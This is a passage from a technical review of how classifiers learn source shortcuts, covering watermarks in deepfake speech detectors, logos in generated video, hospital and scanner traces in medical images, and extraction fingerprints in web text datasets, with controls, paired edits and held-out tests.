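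Comparing many maps can help. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks image regions by importance, compares several models' rankings across a whole dataset, and tests the differences statistically. Maps can also suggest what to edit. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026), annotators noticed that maps of three detectors often marked natural breaths as evidence of real speech. Adding and removing breaths would show whether the detectors rely on them.

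### Held-out-source tests

A model's performance on new sources matters in its own right, but when it drops, the cause is hard to establish. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shortcuts from domain shift, a change in conditions that makes the task harder even for a model that learned the right features. Sending audio over a telephone line is one example of domain shift.

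The new source may also be inherently harder to classify. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) reports that detectors had equal error rates of 37 to 50 percent on speech from a generator absent from their training data. Guessing gives 50 percent. The paper suggests this is likely because the generator's speech is inherently harder to detect.

A good score on a new source can also mislead, because that source may carry the same artifact. The speech generators Chatterbox and DramaBox add the same watermark by default, according to the documentation of *WASP*, a collection of speech recordings with and without watermarks. A detector trained on speech from one and tested on speech from the other could score well by relying on the watermark.

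Testing a second model trained without the artifact gives a useful comparison. On pictures without watermarks, Clark and colleagues' classifiers scored an AUROC of 86.3 after training on the set where most dogs had a watermark, and 89.8 after training on pictures with no watermarks. The shortcut seems to have lowered the score by about 3.5 points. Those trained on the watermarked set dropped further, to 79.0, on the balanced test set, because many cats there had the watermark that the classifiers had learned to associate with dogs. A held-out source that merely lacks the artifact can therefore make the shortcut look less harmful than it is.

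### Paired edits

If a paired edit consistently changes the output, the model responds to the edit. Adebayo and colleagues scored this response by adding the tag to untagged pictures that the model did not assign to the tag's class, then counting how many switched to that class. They treated a model as relying on the artifact if more than 85 percent switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent did.

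The hard part of the test is making an edit that changes only the artifact. Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence to the start of both real and fake recordings, which left the speech unchanged. They measured detection cost, a weighted combination of missed fakes and false alarms. It rose from 0.004 to roughly 0.26 for a detector with standard training, and fell from 0.20 to 0.18 for one trained on recordings with the silence trimmed. The second detector was much less sensitive to silence but far worse on the unedited recordings.

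When Rubio and colleagues instead removed all sound below 2 kilohertz, every detector performed much worse, which they attribute to the loss of genuine traces of speech synthesis. An edit that destroys real evidence will also hurt a model that doesn't use shortcuts, so a drop in performance after such an edit is weak evidence that a model relies on them.

A model can also respond to an artifact for reasons unrelated to its training data. In *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a detector trained on recordings without added watermarks. When they watermarked three quarters of the test recordings, both real and fake, the equal error rate rose from 7.3 to 9.9 percent with WavMark and to 7.5 percent with AudioSeal. The detector had no opportunity to learn that either watermark meant "fake"; the watermarks just altered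 the sound. Distinguishing this kind of disturbance from a learned shortcut requires a second model as a control.

### Watermarked speech and a control

Watermarks can end up under only one label in a dataset without anyone intending it. Google watermarks all its AI-generated imagery, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025), and Resemble AI's speech generator Chatterbox adds an inaudible watermark called PerTh to every clip. Genuine recordings normally have no such watermark, so in a dataset of real and generated speech, only the generated clips may be watermarked.

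Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, tested what a detector learns from such a collection. They trained two AASIST detectors on ASVspoof 2019, the dataset in which the length of silences had given fakes away. For one detector, they added the PerTh watermark to every fake training clip but not to the real speech. The control detector learned from the original clips. They kept all other settings identical and trimmed the silences so that neither detector could use their length.

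They then tested both detectors on the same 71,237 recordings, varying which classes carried the watermark. The table gives equal error rates (lower is better), the measure used in the silence test, averaged over three training runs.

| Watermark in the test recordings | Control | Trained on watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| On fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| On real speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
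| On both | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The detector trained on watermarked fakes looked almost perfect on test data that matched its training data. When the fakes had no watermark, it made more than twice as many errors as the control. When the real speech had the watermark instead, its error rate was far above 50 percent, so it tended to rank real recordings as more likely to be fake than the fakes themselves.

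The two detectors differed only in whether their fake training clips were watermarked, so comparing them shows whether that watermark caused the effect. If PerTh had only distorted the sound, it should have disturbed both detectors to a similar degree. Compared with the test without watermarks, marking the real speech raised the control's error by 2.6 points and the other detector's by 43.4. Marking the fakes lowered the control's error by 3.1 points and the other detector's by 30.5. The control's small shifts suggest that PerTh may make any recording sound slightly more artificial, although they are not much larger than the variation between training runs. The rest of the effect must come from the watermark on the fake training clips.

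The result also held for two detector designs other than AASIST. Trained on watermarked fakes, these detectors had error rates of 0.3 and 0.5 percent when the test fakes were watermarked, about 20 and 22 percent when no test audio was, and 80 and 67 percent when only the real speech was. Their controls had error rates between 5.4 and 10.8 percent in all three tests.

The equal error rate can understate the harm because it uses a new threshold for each test, whereas a detector in use has a fixed one. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the detector trained on watermarked fakes flagged 58 percent of marked real recordings as fake, against 0.3 percent for the control. This false positive rate was the same whether or not the fakes were marked too. The 17.4 percent equal error rate in the last row looks mild only because the marked fakes also scored high. The detector also missed 80 percent of unmarked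 fakes, against 37 percent for the control.

Even so, the 31.2 percent error rate is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the detector had learned something about fake speech besides the watermark. It learned this even though the watermark predicted the label perfectly in training, which an artifact would not do in most real collections.

### A commercial detector

Müller and Debus next looked for the same shortcut in a commercial detector they could access only through its public interface. To do this, they built WASP, a set of about 7,000 clips made from about 1,400 original recordings, roughly 1,000 synthetic and 400 genuine. They generated the synthetic speech with six systems whose built-in watermarks they had switched off, then added each watermark afterwards. Every marked clip therefore has an otherwise identical unmarked partner, as required for a paired edit.

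The test used 100 genuine English clips for each watermark. The detector labelled 4 percent of them fake without a watermark and 13 percent with PerTh. Its average score for how fake a clip seemed rose from 7.8 to 19.3 percent. The vendor confirmed that the detector's training data included a substantial amount of speech from three generators that add PerTh by default.

This detector flagged nearly all the fakes, with or without the watermark, and gave them average scores near 99 percent. Müller and Debus think it learned genuine traces of synthesis as well as the watermark. If either is enough for a high score, adding the watermark can make real speech look fake, and the detector can still catch fakes without the watermark from their other traces.

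Reliance on an artifact can thus be partial and one-sided. An edit test on fakes alone would have suggested that the detector ignored the watermark, because a mark can barely raise scores that are already near 99 percent. Paired edits need to cover both classes, with the artifact added to examples that normally lack it and absent from examples that normally have it. The fakes may also have been easy to detect, because the vendor had trained on three of the six generators in WASP. It remains unknown how well the detector would do on unmarked speech from an unfamiliar generator.

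The other watermarks give weaker evidence. SilentCipher raised the false positive rate to 10 percent and AudioSeal raised it to 7 percent, while WavMark lowered it to zero. Müller and Debus suggest that the rate rises with how often each watermark appeared in training, but AudioSeal's rise was only three clips, smaller than the four-clip fall with WavMark that they treat as no effect. All the watermarks together, including PerTh, gave a rate of 8 percent, lower than PerTh alone.

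The commercial test also had no control. It shows that the mark changed the detector's output, and the vendor's account of its training data explains why. Müller works for Resemble AI, which makes PerTh. In a summary on the company's website, also titled *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller (2026) acknowledges that outsiders cannot verify the vendor's explanation.

### Marking both classes

Müller and Debus tested a remedy that made the watermark uninformative. They retrained AASIST on the original clips plus a copy of every clip, real or fake, with the PerTh watermark added, so that half of each class had the watermark. They then compared the retrained detector with the two earlier ones on recordings without watermarks, including two collections not used in training, ASVspoof 2021 and In-the-Wild.

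| Test recordings, none watermarked | Control | Watermark on fakes only | Watermark on half of each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 13.8% | 31.2% | 14.4% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | 14.3% | 23.0% | 14.6% |
| In-the-Wild | 18.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |

The retrained detector did about as well as the control on all three sets. Adding PerTh to real speech now changed its false positive rate by less than one percentage point.

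Results on the two new collections also show why a held-out-source test needs a control. The detector trained on watermarked fakes had an error rate of 0.7 percent on test data of the kind it was trained on and 27.4 percent on In-the-Wild. The control's error rate on In-the-Wild was 18.7 percent, so the shortcut accounts for about 9 points of the increase. The rest reflects how hard the recordings are for this detector design.

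Müller and Debus tested the repair only with PerTh, and it may not work for other watermarks. Zhang and colleagues trained a different detector on data in which half the recordings, real and fake, had one of nine kinds of watermark. They then added kinds not used in training to three quarters of the In-the-Wild recordings. The detector's equal error rate was 15.7 percent, compared with 13.4 percent for one trained without watermarks. After a repair, testers therefore need to repeat the paired edits with each watermark likely to appear in the detector's input.

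### Visible watermarks in generated video

Some video generators put a visible logo on their output. In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) tested ten detectors of generated video on 6,500 clips from real sources and five generators. They made paired edits, using software to remove the logos from fake clips and fill in the gaps, and adding the logo of OpenAI's generator Sora 2 to real clips.

Removing the logos lowered the share of fakes that the detectors caught by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Adding the Sora 2 logo to real clips lowered the share correctly labelled real by up to 9.0 points, although two detectors showed no significant change. These average effects are much smaller than those in the audio experiment, but the effect of removing logos varied by generator. For the four detectors that Wang and colleagues examined by generator, removing Sora 2's prominent logo lowered detection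 by 11 to 14 points. The drops for Pika and Open-Sora 2, whose marks were faint or partly absent, were about 3 to 6 points.

Filling in the gap left by the logo could itself confuse a detector. To check, Wang and colleagues used the same software to fill an equally large patch elsewhere in the picture, leaving the logo in place. This placebo edit lowered the scores of six of the detectors by 1.4 to 2.0 points, while removing the logo lowered them by 5.5 to 9.1 points. The filling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop.

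RobustSora does not show that the detectors learned the logo from their training clips, because it has no counterpart to the audio study's control, which would be a detector trained on fakes without logos. One of its ten detectors, D3, needs no training and uses a fixed method based on irregularities in motion. It still lost 6.6 points when logos were removed from fakes and 7.5 when one was added to real clips, about as much as the trained detectors. D3 cannot have learned that a logo means "fake", so the logo must affect its motion measurements directly. Some of the drop in the other detectors may have a similar cause.

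Wang and colleagues also retrained the two best detectors with extra clips, including fakes without logos and real clips with one. This recovered 3.4 to 3.8 points on each test and barely changed performance on ordinary clips. They take the recovery as proof that the detectors had relied on the logo. The result fits that explanation, but the extra training data may have introduced a new artifact. The software had filled in gaps only in fake clips, so a detector could have learned to recognise the filling, which would also raise its score on the test fakes. Filling in random patches of the real training clips as well would remove that clue.

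## Checking medical images collected at several hospitals

One hospital rarely has enough patients with a given disease to train a model, so researchers pool images from several. Each hospital can leave traces in its data at almost every step between the patient and the dataset.

### How a hospital gets into an image

Some traces are easy to see. X-ray technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Some machines also print text on the image. Fainter traces come from differences in how manufacturers build their scanners and how each hospital processes and compresses its images.

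To make a digital tissue slide, a laboratory takes a biopsy, preserves it, cuts it into thin sections, stains them with dyes and scans them. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) lists differences between hospitals at each of these steps that are unrelated to the patient's disease.

Hospitals also differ in which patients they send to which machine. Staff use a portable X-ray machine for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so a portable image is more likely to show someone very ill. The type of machine is therefore correlated with the label for a medical reason, unlike the copyright tag on the horse pictures.

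### The pneumonia study

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues cite as an example of a shortcut comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Zech's team collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent of those from NIH and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana.

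The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, keeping each patient's images within a single data split. They used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
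| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 within one hospital and 0.733 within the other. The source-only baseline reached 0.861 on the pooled images, for the same reason as in the earlier two-hospital calculation.

The network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana mainly because it could no longer benefit from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. The drop doesn't show that the network failed on new hospitals, since 0.815 is slightly above its score within either training hospital. Indiana also had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

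The Mount Sinai network provides a rough control. It was trained without NIH images, so it could not learn that pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. It still scored 0.862 on the pooled images, perhaps because Mount Sinai's patients were more seriously ill. Adding NIH training images raised this score to 0.931 but barely changed the scores within each hospital. Most of the gain must therefore have come from ranking patients from one hospital against patients from the other.

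Zech and colleagues tested this explanation with five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate in every group at 5 percent but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
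| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the rates became more unequal, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The rise is clear, but the fall is less certain because the small number of cases makes the confidence intervals overlap. The fall does, however, appear in all four groups with unequal rates.

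A separate network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of over 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6 percent of the Indiana images. Heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify NIH with at least 95 percent certainty from each of about 36 regions, on average.

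Even within Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Zech and colleagues found out why only when they inspected the images afterwards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted brightness, so that air appeared white. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1 percent against 32.8 percent), so training on a single hospital's images does not rule out a provenance shortcut.

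The datasets also differed in how they were labeled. Software assigned Mount Sinai's labels from written reports and counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility. The other two datasets used stricter rules, so some of the difference in pneumonia rates may come from the labeling.

### COVID-19 and knee X-rays

This imbalance was complete in some early datasets for detecting COVID-19, which took infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on chest X-rays combined this way. The networks were highly accurate on new images from the same collections but much less accurate on images from other hospitals. Attribution maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the markers for left and right.

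Hospital traces also appear in knee X-rays. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling reported that a network could identify the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with over 95 percent accuracy. They also trained networks on the same X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and these did better than chance. Hill and colleagues attribute this result to confounding factors in the images rather than to any effect of diet on the knee.

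### What survives normalisation

An obvious response is to make the images as alike as possible before training. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested how much this helps. They took 100,000 frontal chest X-rays from each of four public datasets (NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest). They saved the images in the same format with the same compression setting, resized them to the same dimensions and adjusted their brightness to a common scale. They also cropped the images to the lungs and covered the top corners, where markers usually appear, with black squares.

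A standard image network still classified images by dataset with 99.3 percent accuracy on patients outside its training data. Dack and Dai then removed more information and retrained the network each time. The scores below are F1 scores, which are close to accuracy when all datasets are the same size.

| What the network received | Score (guessing gives about 25) |
|---|---|
| Cropped image | 99.3 |
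| Lungs, heart and main artery only | 99.0 |
| Cropped image cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8 |
| Cropped image reduced to 32 by 32 pixels | 93.7 |
| Outlines of organs and bones | 88.6 |
| Cropped image with all its pixels shuffled | 62.5 |

Dack and Dai conclude that the network recognizes an image's source mainly by brightness and texture, and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The results with shuffled patches support the first part, since the network hardly needed the arrangement of the chest. But the outlines contain no brightness or texture, and the network still reached 88.6 percent accuracy with them. PadChest images, for example, had larger lung areas on average than the others. This difference could come from the patients, their distance from the machine, the cropping at the hospital or the software that drew the outlines.

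Using the same compression setting for every image also does not erase earlier processing. The datasets arrived in different formats and sizes, and resizing can leave traces of the original size, as Saleknia and Sabokrou argue for photographs. The experiment cannot separate these causes. It shows that a model can recognize which dataset an image came from, but because Dack and Dai did not train a disease classifier, it does not show that one would rely on this information. Applying the same preprocessing to every image therefore does not replace testing a model for shortcuts.

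### The Robustness Index

Researchers who study tissue slides often start from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on unlabelled tissue images. The model converts each small square of a slide, called a patch, into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then train a simple classifier on the embeddings for their own task. If the embeddings group patches by hospital, any classifier trained on them can learn to use the hospital as a shortcut.

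De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the Robustness Index to measure this. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the embedding of every patch in a collection that covers several cancer types and hospitals.
2. For each patch, find the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours.
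3. Count how many of the 50 have the same cancer type, and how many come from the same hospital.
4. Add up each count over all patches, then divide the total for cancer type by the total for hospital.

A value above 1 means that neighbours share a cancer type more often than a hospital. Suppose the 50 neighbours of a typical patch divide as follows:

| | Same hospital | Another hospital |
|---|---|---|
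| Same cancer type | 25 | 5 |
| Another cancer type | 15 | 5 |

Thirty neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, so the index is 30/40, or 0.75.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten publicly available foundation models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five hospitals. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings identified the hospital with 93 to 99 percent accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69 to 83 percent.

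### Errors from the same hospital

De Jong and colleagues also traced how the hospital a patch came from leads to wrong diagnoses. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours in the training data. When it made a mistake, they could list the neighbours responsible, which were those with the cancer type it had wrongly assigned.

For this test they used only breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five hospitals. If the hospital had no effect, about one in five of the neighbours responsible for an error would come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for every model. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same hospital more than 95 percent of the time. A breast cancer patch, for example, was labelled as colon cancer because it resembled colon patches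 from its own hospital.

This is stronger evidence than a source classifier provides, because it connects the hospital to particular errors. It applies directly only to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which use the whole embedding. Other classifiers, such as logistic regression, can learn to ignore parts of it. De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression more often misclassified the same patches. They take this as a sign that the hospital affects logistic regression too, although some patches may be hard for any classifier.

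### Twenty models compared

The original index has a weakness. A neighbour with the same cancer type and the same hospital adds one to both totals, so it pulls the ratio towards 1 without showing which of the two made the patches similar. Kömen and colleagues, who include de Jong, changed the formula for a public benchmark called PathoROB. It ignores patches from the same slide and counts only neighbours that share one property but not the other:

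$$\text{Robustness Index} = \frac{\text{same biology, other hospital}}{\text{same biology, other hospital} + \text{other biology, same hospital}}$$

"Biology" here means the class of tissue, such as a cancer type or tumour versus normal. This version runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means the two kinds of neighbour are equally common. The example above gives 5/(5 + 15), or 0.25. Scores on the two scales are not comparable.

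PathoROB covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Kömen and colleagues tested 20 foundation models and found shortcomings in all of them. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) write in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that scores in an earlier version of the study ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that models trained on more data tended to score higher. HealthCapital's summary of the published study, *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' embeddings with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. It also describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

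Average scores hide large differences between datasets. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that its repair raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and also gives separate results for each dataset. Before the repair, Phikon-v2 scored 0.77 on oesophageal tissue but only 0.02 on Camelyon, a set of lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals. Three of the hospitals used the same type of scanner, and their patches formed a single cluster in Phikon-v2's embeddings. The other two each had a different scanner, and their patches formed separate clusters. Much of what looks like a hospital's signature may therefore come from its scanner.

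Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found another limit of the index. On Camelyon, the standard procedure uses only 11 neighbours per patch. For 54 to 90 percent of patches, depending on the model, every neighbour shared both the patch's tissue class and its hospital, or neither, so those patches contributed nothing to the index. As a result, the index compared models on different subsets of the data.

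For each patch, their alternative compares the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same biology from other hospitals with the average distance to the five nearest patches with different biology from the same hospital. The score is positive if the patches with the same biology are closer. On Camelyon, 13 of 20 pathology models had a positive median score, but every model had some patches with negative scores. The share of negative scores, counting the rare ties, ranged from 9 percent for GenBio-PathFM to 99 percent for Hibou-L.

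Grisi and colleagues then tested whether such scores predict shortcut learning. They trained simple classifiers on each model's embeddings while increasing the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training data. Models with higher scores tended to lose less accuracy. The rank correlation between score and resistance to accuracy loss was 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The Robustness Index predicted the losses about as well. The new score's correlations fell to between 0.64 and 0.85 on hospitals absent from training, partly because images from new hospitals pose difficulties unrelated to the shortcut.

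Neither measure adds much to a source classifier for ranking models. On Camelyon, ranking models by how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier recognised the hospital gave almost the same order in reverse. The distance score is more useful for finding individual patches at risk.

Other tests had more favourable results. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that pathology foundation models withstood realistic image changes better than older networks, although the largest were no more robust than mid-sized ones. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* varied the staining and scanning of soft tissue tumour slides under controlled conditions and found encouraging robustness in several models, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. These results are compatible with PathoROB's, because a classifier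 can tolerate a change of scanner when the scanner did not predict the diagnosis in its training data, and still use the scanner when it did.

### Varying the link between device and disease

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, measured how strong the correlation between device and diagnosis must be before a model relies on it. They studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer kind of scan that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. They used scans of 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, and 142 healthy people. All the scans came from one hospital, which had used two devices of the same model.

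The devices differed in faulty sensors and background noise, among other things. Bender and colleagues corrected the scans in five steps, which made the visible differences much smaller, but a source classifier still identified the device perfectly. When given only squares of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1 percent of the image, it reached an AUC of 0.98 with all wavelengths of light and 0.74 with only one.

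They then trained disease classifiers on nine versions of the data. Each training set had 96 people, with equal numbers of healthy and ill people and equal numbers from each device. The sets differed only in how device and disease were paired, which they measured with the phi coefficient. It is 0 when device and disease are unrelated, and 1 or −1 when each device scanned only healthy people or only ill people.

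| Size of phi | Ill people scanned on one device | Healthy people scanned on the same device |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| 0.25 | 30 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| 0.5 | 36 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| 1 | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The test set had 16 people in each of the four combinations of device and health. When device and health were unrelated in the training data, the classifier did about equally well on both devices. Bias was already visible at an imbalance of 0.25, which could easily arise by chance in a small study. At 0.5, the classifier correctly classified healthy people as healthy 50 percentage points more often on the device that had scanned most of the healthy people in training. At 1, its predictions depended entirely on the device.

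These thresholds will not hold everywhere. The disease was hard to detect, with an AUC of about 0.77 at best, and the device was easy to recognise, which favours the shortcut. The two devices were also different versions of the model, so two devices of the same version might be harder to tell apart.

The balanced test set is worth copying because it lets researchers calculate how a model would score under any correlation between device and illness. Suppose a classifier detects 90 percent of ill people on device A and 50 percent on device B. It will detect 80 percent of the ill people in a test set if three quarters of them come from A, but 60 percent if three quarters come from B. An ordinary test set gives only one of these numbers, usually the one for the mix of devices in the training data.

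### How to split the data

As with source classifiers, all images from one patient have to be in the same data split. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a study in which putting patches from the same patient in both training and test sets inflated performance estimates by up to 41 percent. In their own test on prostate cancer, classifiers scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower on patches from an unseen slide than on new patches from a slide used in training.

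The next step is to hold out whole hospitals. With five hospitals, researchers can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each has been the test hospital once. Data from the held-out hospital should not be used to choose settings or the threshold for a positive diagnosis. The model's score there is best reported next to its score within each training hospital, not next to a pooled score such as the 0.931 in the pneumonia study. The held-out hospital also needs enough ill patients, because a few dozen cases leave a wide margin of error.

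The hospital's name may not identify an image's source precisely enough. Mount Sinai's departments had different machines and different pneumonia rates, so it helps to record the department and device as well. It also helps to record the date, because devices age and receive repairs. If researchers scan healthy volunteers one year and patients the next, a model may learn to recognise the year.

Before training, researchers should count the patients in every combination of source and diagnosis. If each has enough, they can draw a training set with the same disease rate at each hospital, as Zech and colleagues did, and a balanced test set like the one in the photoacoustic study.

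### When each hospital supplies only one class

Suppose one hospital sends only tumour slides and another sends only healthy tissue. A model that recognises only the hospital will then score perfectly on any random split, so the source-only baseline has an AUC of 1. The AUC can't be calculated within either hospital, because neither has both ill and healthy patients. Holding out one hospital for testing leaves only one class to train on. Reweighting the examples can't supply the missing combinations of hospital and diagnosis, and the chest X-ray results show why standardising the images is not enough.

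The most useful step is to collect some of the missing cases, namely healthy tissue from the first hospital and tumours from the second. Even a modest number may help, judging by LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof for a small network.

If the hospitals cannot supply those cases, researchers can at least test the model on images from a third hospital that has both classes. Comparing ill and healthy patients within that hospital shows whether the model learned anything about the disease. For tissue slides, researchers can also rescan every slide on one machine. This removes the scanner as a clue, but differences in cutting and staining remain. The original and new scans of each slide also form a paired edit.

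A hospital that supplies only one class can also cause trouble when several others supply both. If all its patients are healthy, training on its images teaches the model that this hospital's traces mean "healthy". The images may be more useful held out for testing how often the model raises a false alarm on an unfamiliar scanner, though they cannot show whether the model would find a tumour there.

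## Checking scraped web text

The source of web text is often as much the software that collected a page as the person who wrote it. Most public datasets for training language models start from Common Crawl, but each developer extracts the text and filters the pages a little differently.

### How extraction and filtering mark a text

A crawler receives a web page as HTML, code that mixes the article with menus, adverts and layout instructions. A program called an extractor keeps the article and discards the rest. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three extractors that makers of large datasets use. JusText looks for full sentences and usually drops tables altogether. Trafilatura converts tables to Markdown but can lose the contents of cells. Resiliparse separates columns with spaces but sometimes runs them together. An extractor that is too lenient leaves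 menus in the text.

Filtering also leaves traces in the data. Developers remove very short pages, near-duplicates and pages in the wrong language. Some remove every page with a curly bracket because it usually indicates code, which leaves the dataset with no curly brackets. Others score pages with a model and keep the highest-scoring ones, which changes the mix of topics and vocabulary.

The choice of extractor affects which pages pass the filters. Li and colleagues ran the same crawl through each extractor and then through the same filters. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61 percent survived in only one. Some of this is chance, because removing near-duplicates can leave a different copy of the same article each time. But a second round of duplicate removal on the combined data cut it by only 7 to 8 percent, so chance explains little of the difference. Models trained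 on the three versions did about equally well on standard benchmarks, but they differed on questions about tables after pages with tables were added to the training data. The model trained on resiliparse's text scored 11.9 percent, against 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText.

### Telling seven datasets apart

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) repeated Liu and He's image experiment with text. They used seven datasets drawn from Common Crawl: C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb, DolmaCC, RedPajama-V2, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. They trained a small language model with 160 million parameters to identify which dataset a passage came from, using 160 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per dataset, and tested it on 8,192 new passages from each.

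C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb use similar basic filters, yet the classifier identified the right dataset 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, which also use a trained model to select pages, were easier to recognise. When the classifier had to distinguish between these two and any one of the other datasets, it scored 85 to 94 percent.

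Two machine-learning researchers tried to tell C4 passages from FineWeb passages after studying samples of both. They were right on 63 percent of 100 passages, while a classifier scored about 87 percent on the same task. Two people are too few for a precise estimate of human ability, but the gap is large.

Some differences are obvious once pointed out. DCLM-Baseline has frequent blank lines between sentences, which resiliparse inserted, and FineWeb-Edu has many scientific and educational pages. C4 and FineWeb differ more subtly. To find out how, Mansour and Heckel altered the passages from both, using GPT-4o-mini for the rewording, and trained a new classifier on each version.

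| Version of the C4 and FineWeb passages | Accuracy (guessing scores 50) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Reworded sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| Reworded more freely | 79.5% |
| Line breaks, list markers and extra spaces removed | 72.4% |
| Reworded, with instructions to avoid unnecessary formatting | 66.0% |
| Word counts only, with a simpler classifier | 63.5% |

Rewording alone had little effect on classification accuracy, but removing the formatting lowered it by 15 points. Formatting therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the difference between C4 and FineWeb. The 66 percent accuracy that remained after both changes probably reflects mostly content, since GPT-4o-mini had replaced much of the original wording. Broad topics explain little of it, since the two datasets had similar proportions of each theme when Mansour and Heckel sorted passages into thirteen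 themes.

They also trained a small language model on each dataset and measured its perplexity on the others. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On DCLM-Baseline, the model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 54.8, and the one trained on DCLM-Baseline had 32.3. A model trained on equal parts of all seven datasets, with the same total amount of text, reached 33.4 and did best on two outside benchmarks. This held-out-source test shows that the differences between datasets affect how well a language model predicts text, but not whether the C4 model did worse because of the unfamiliar line breaks or the unfamiliar subjects.

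### Training data in a model's own output

The traces also appear in text generated by models trained on these datasets. Mansour and Heckel took three public models, each trained on a different one of the datasets, and had each generate 8,192 passages starting from a single token. A classifier trained only on the datasets themselves identified each passage's source dataset 89.2 percent of the time, almost as often as it did for real passages from the datasets (89.8 percent).

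The same method can roughly estimate how much of each source a developer used. For two models with known training mixtures, the share of output that the classifier assigned to each source was close to the true share. The main errors were between C4 and general Common Crawl text, which overlap because C4 is part of Common Crawl.

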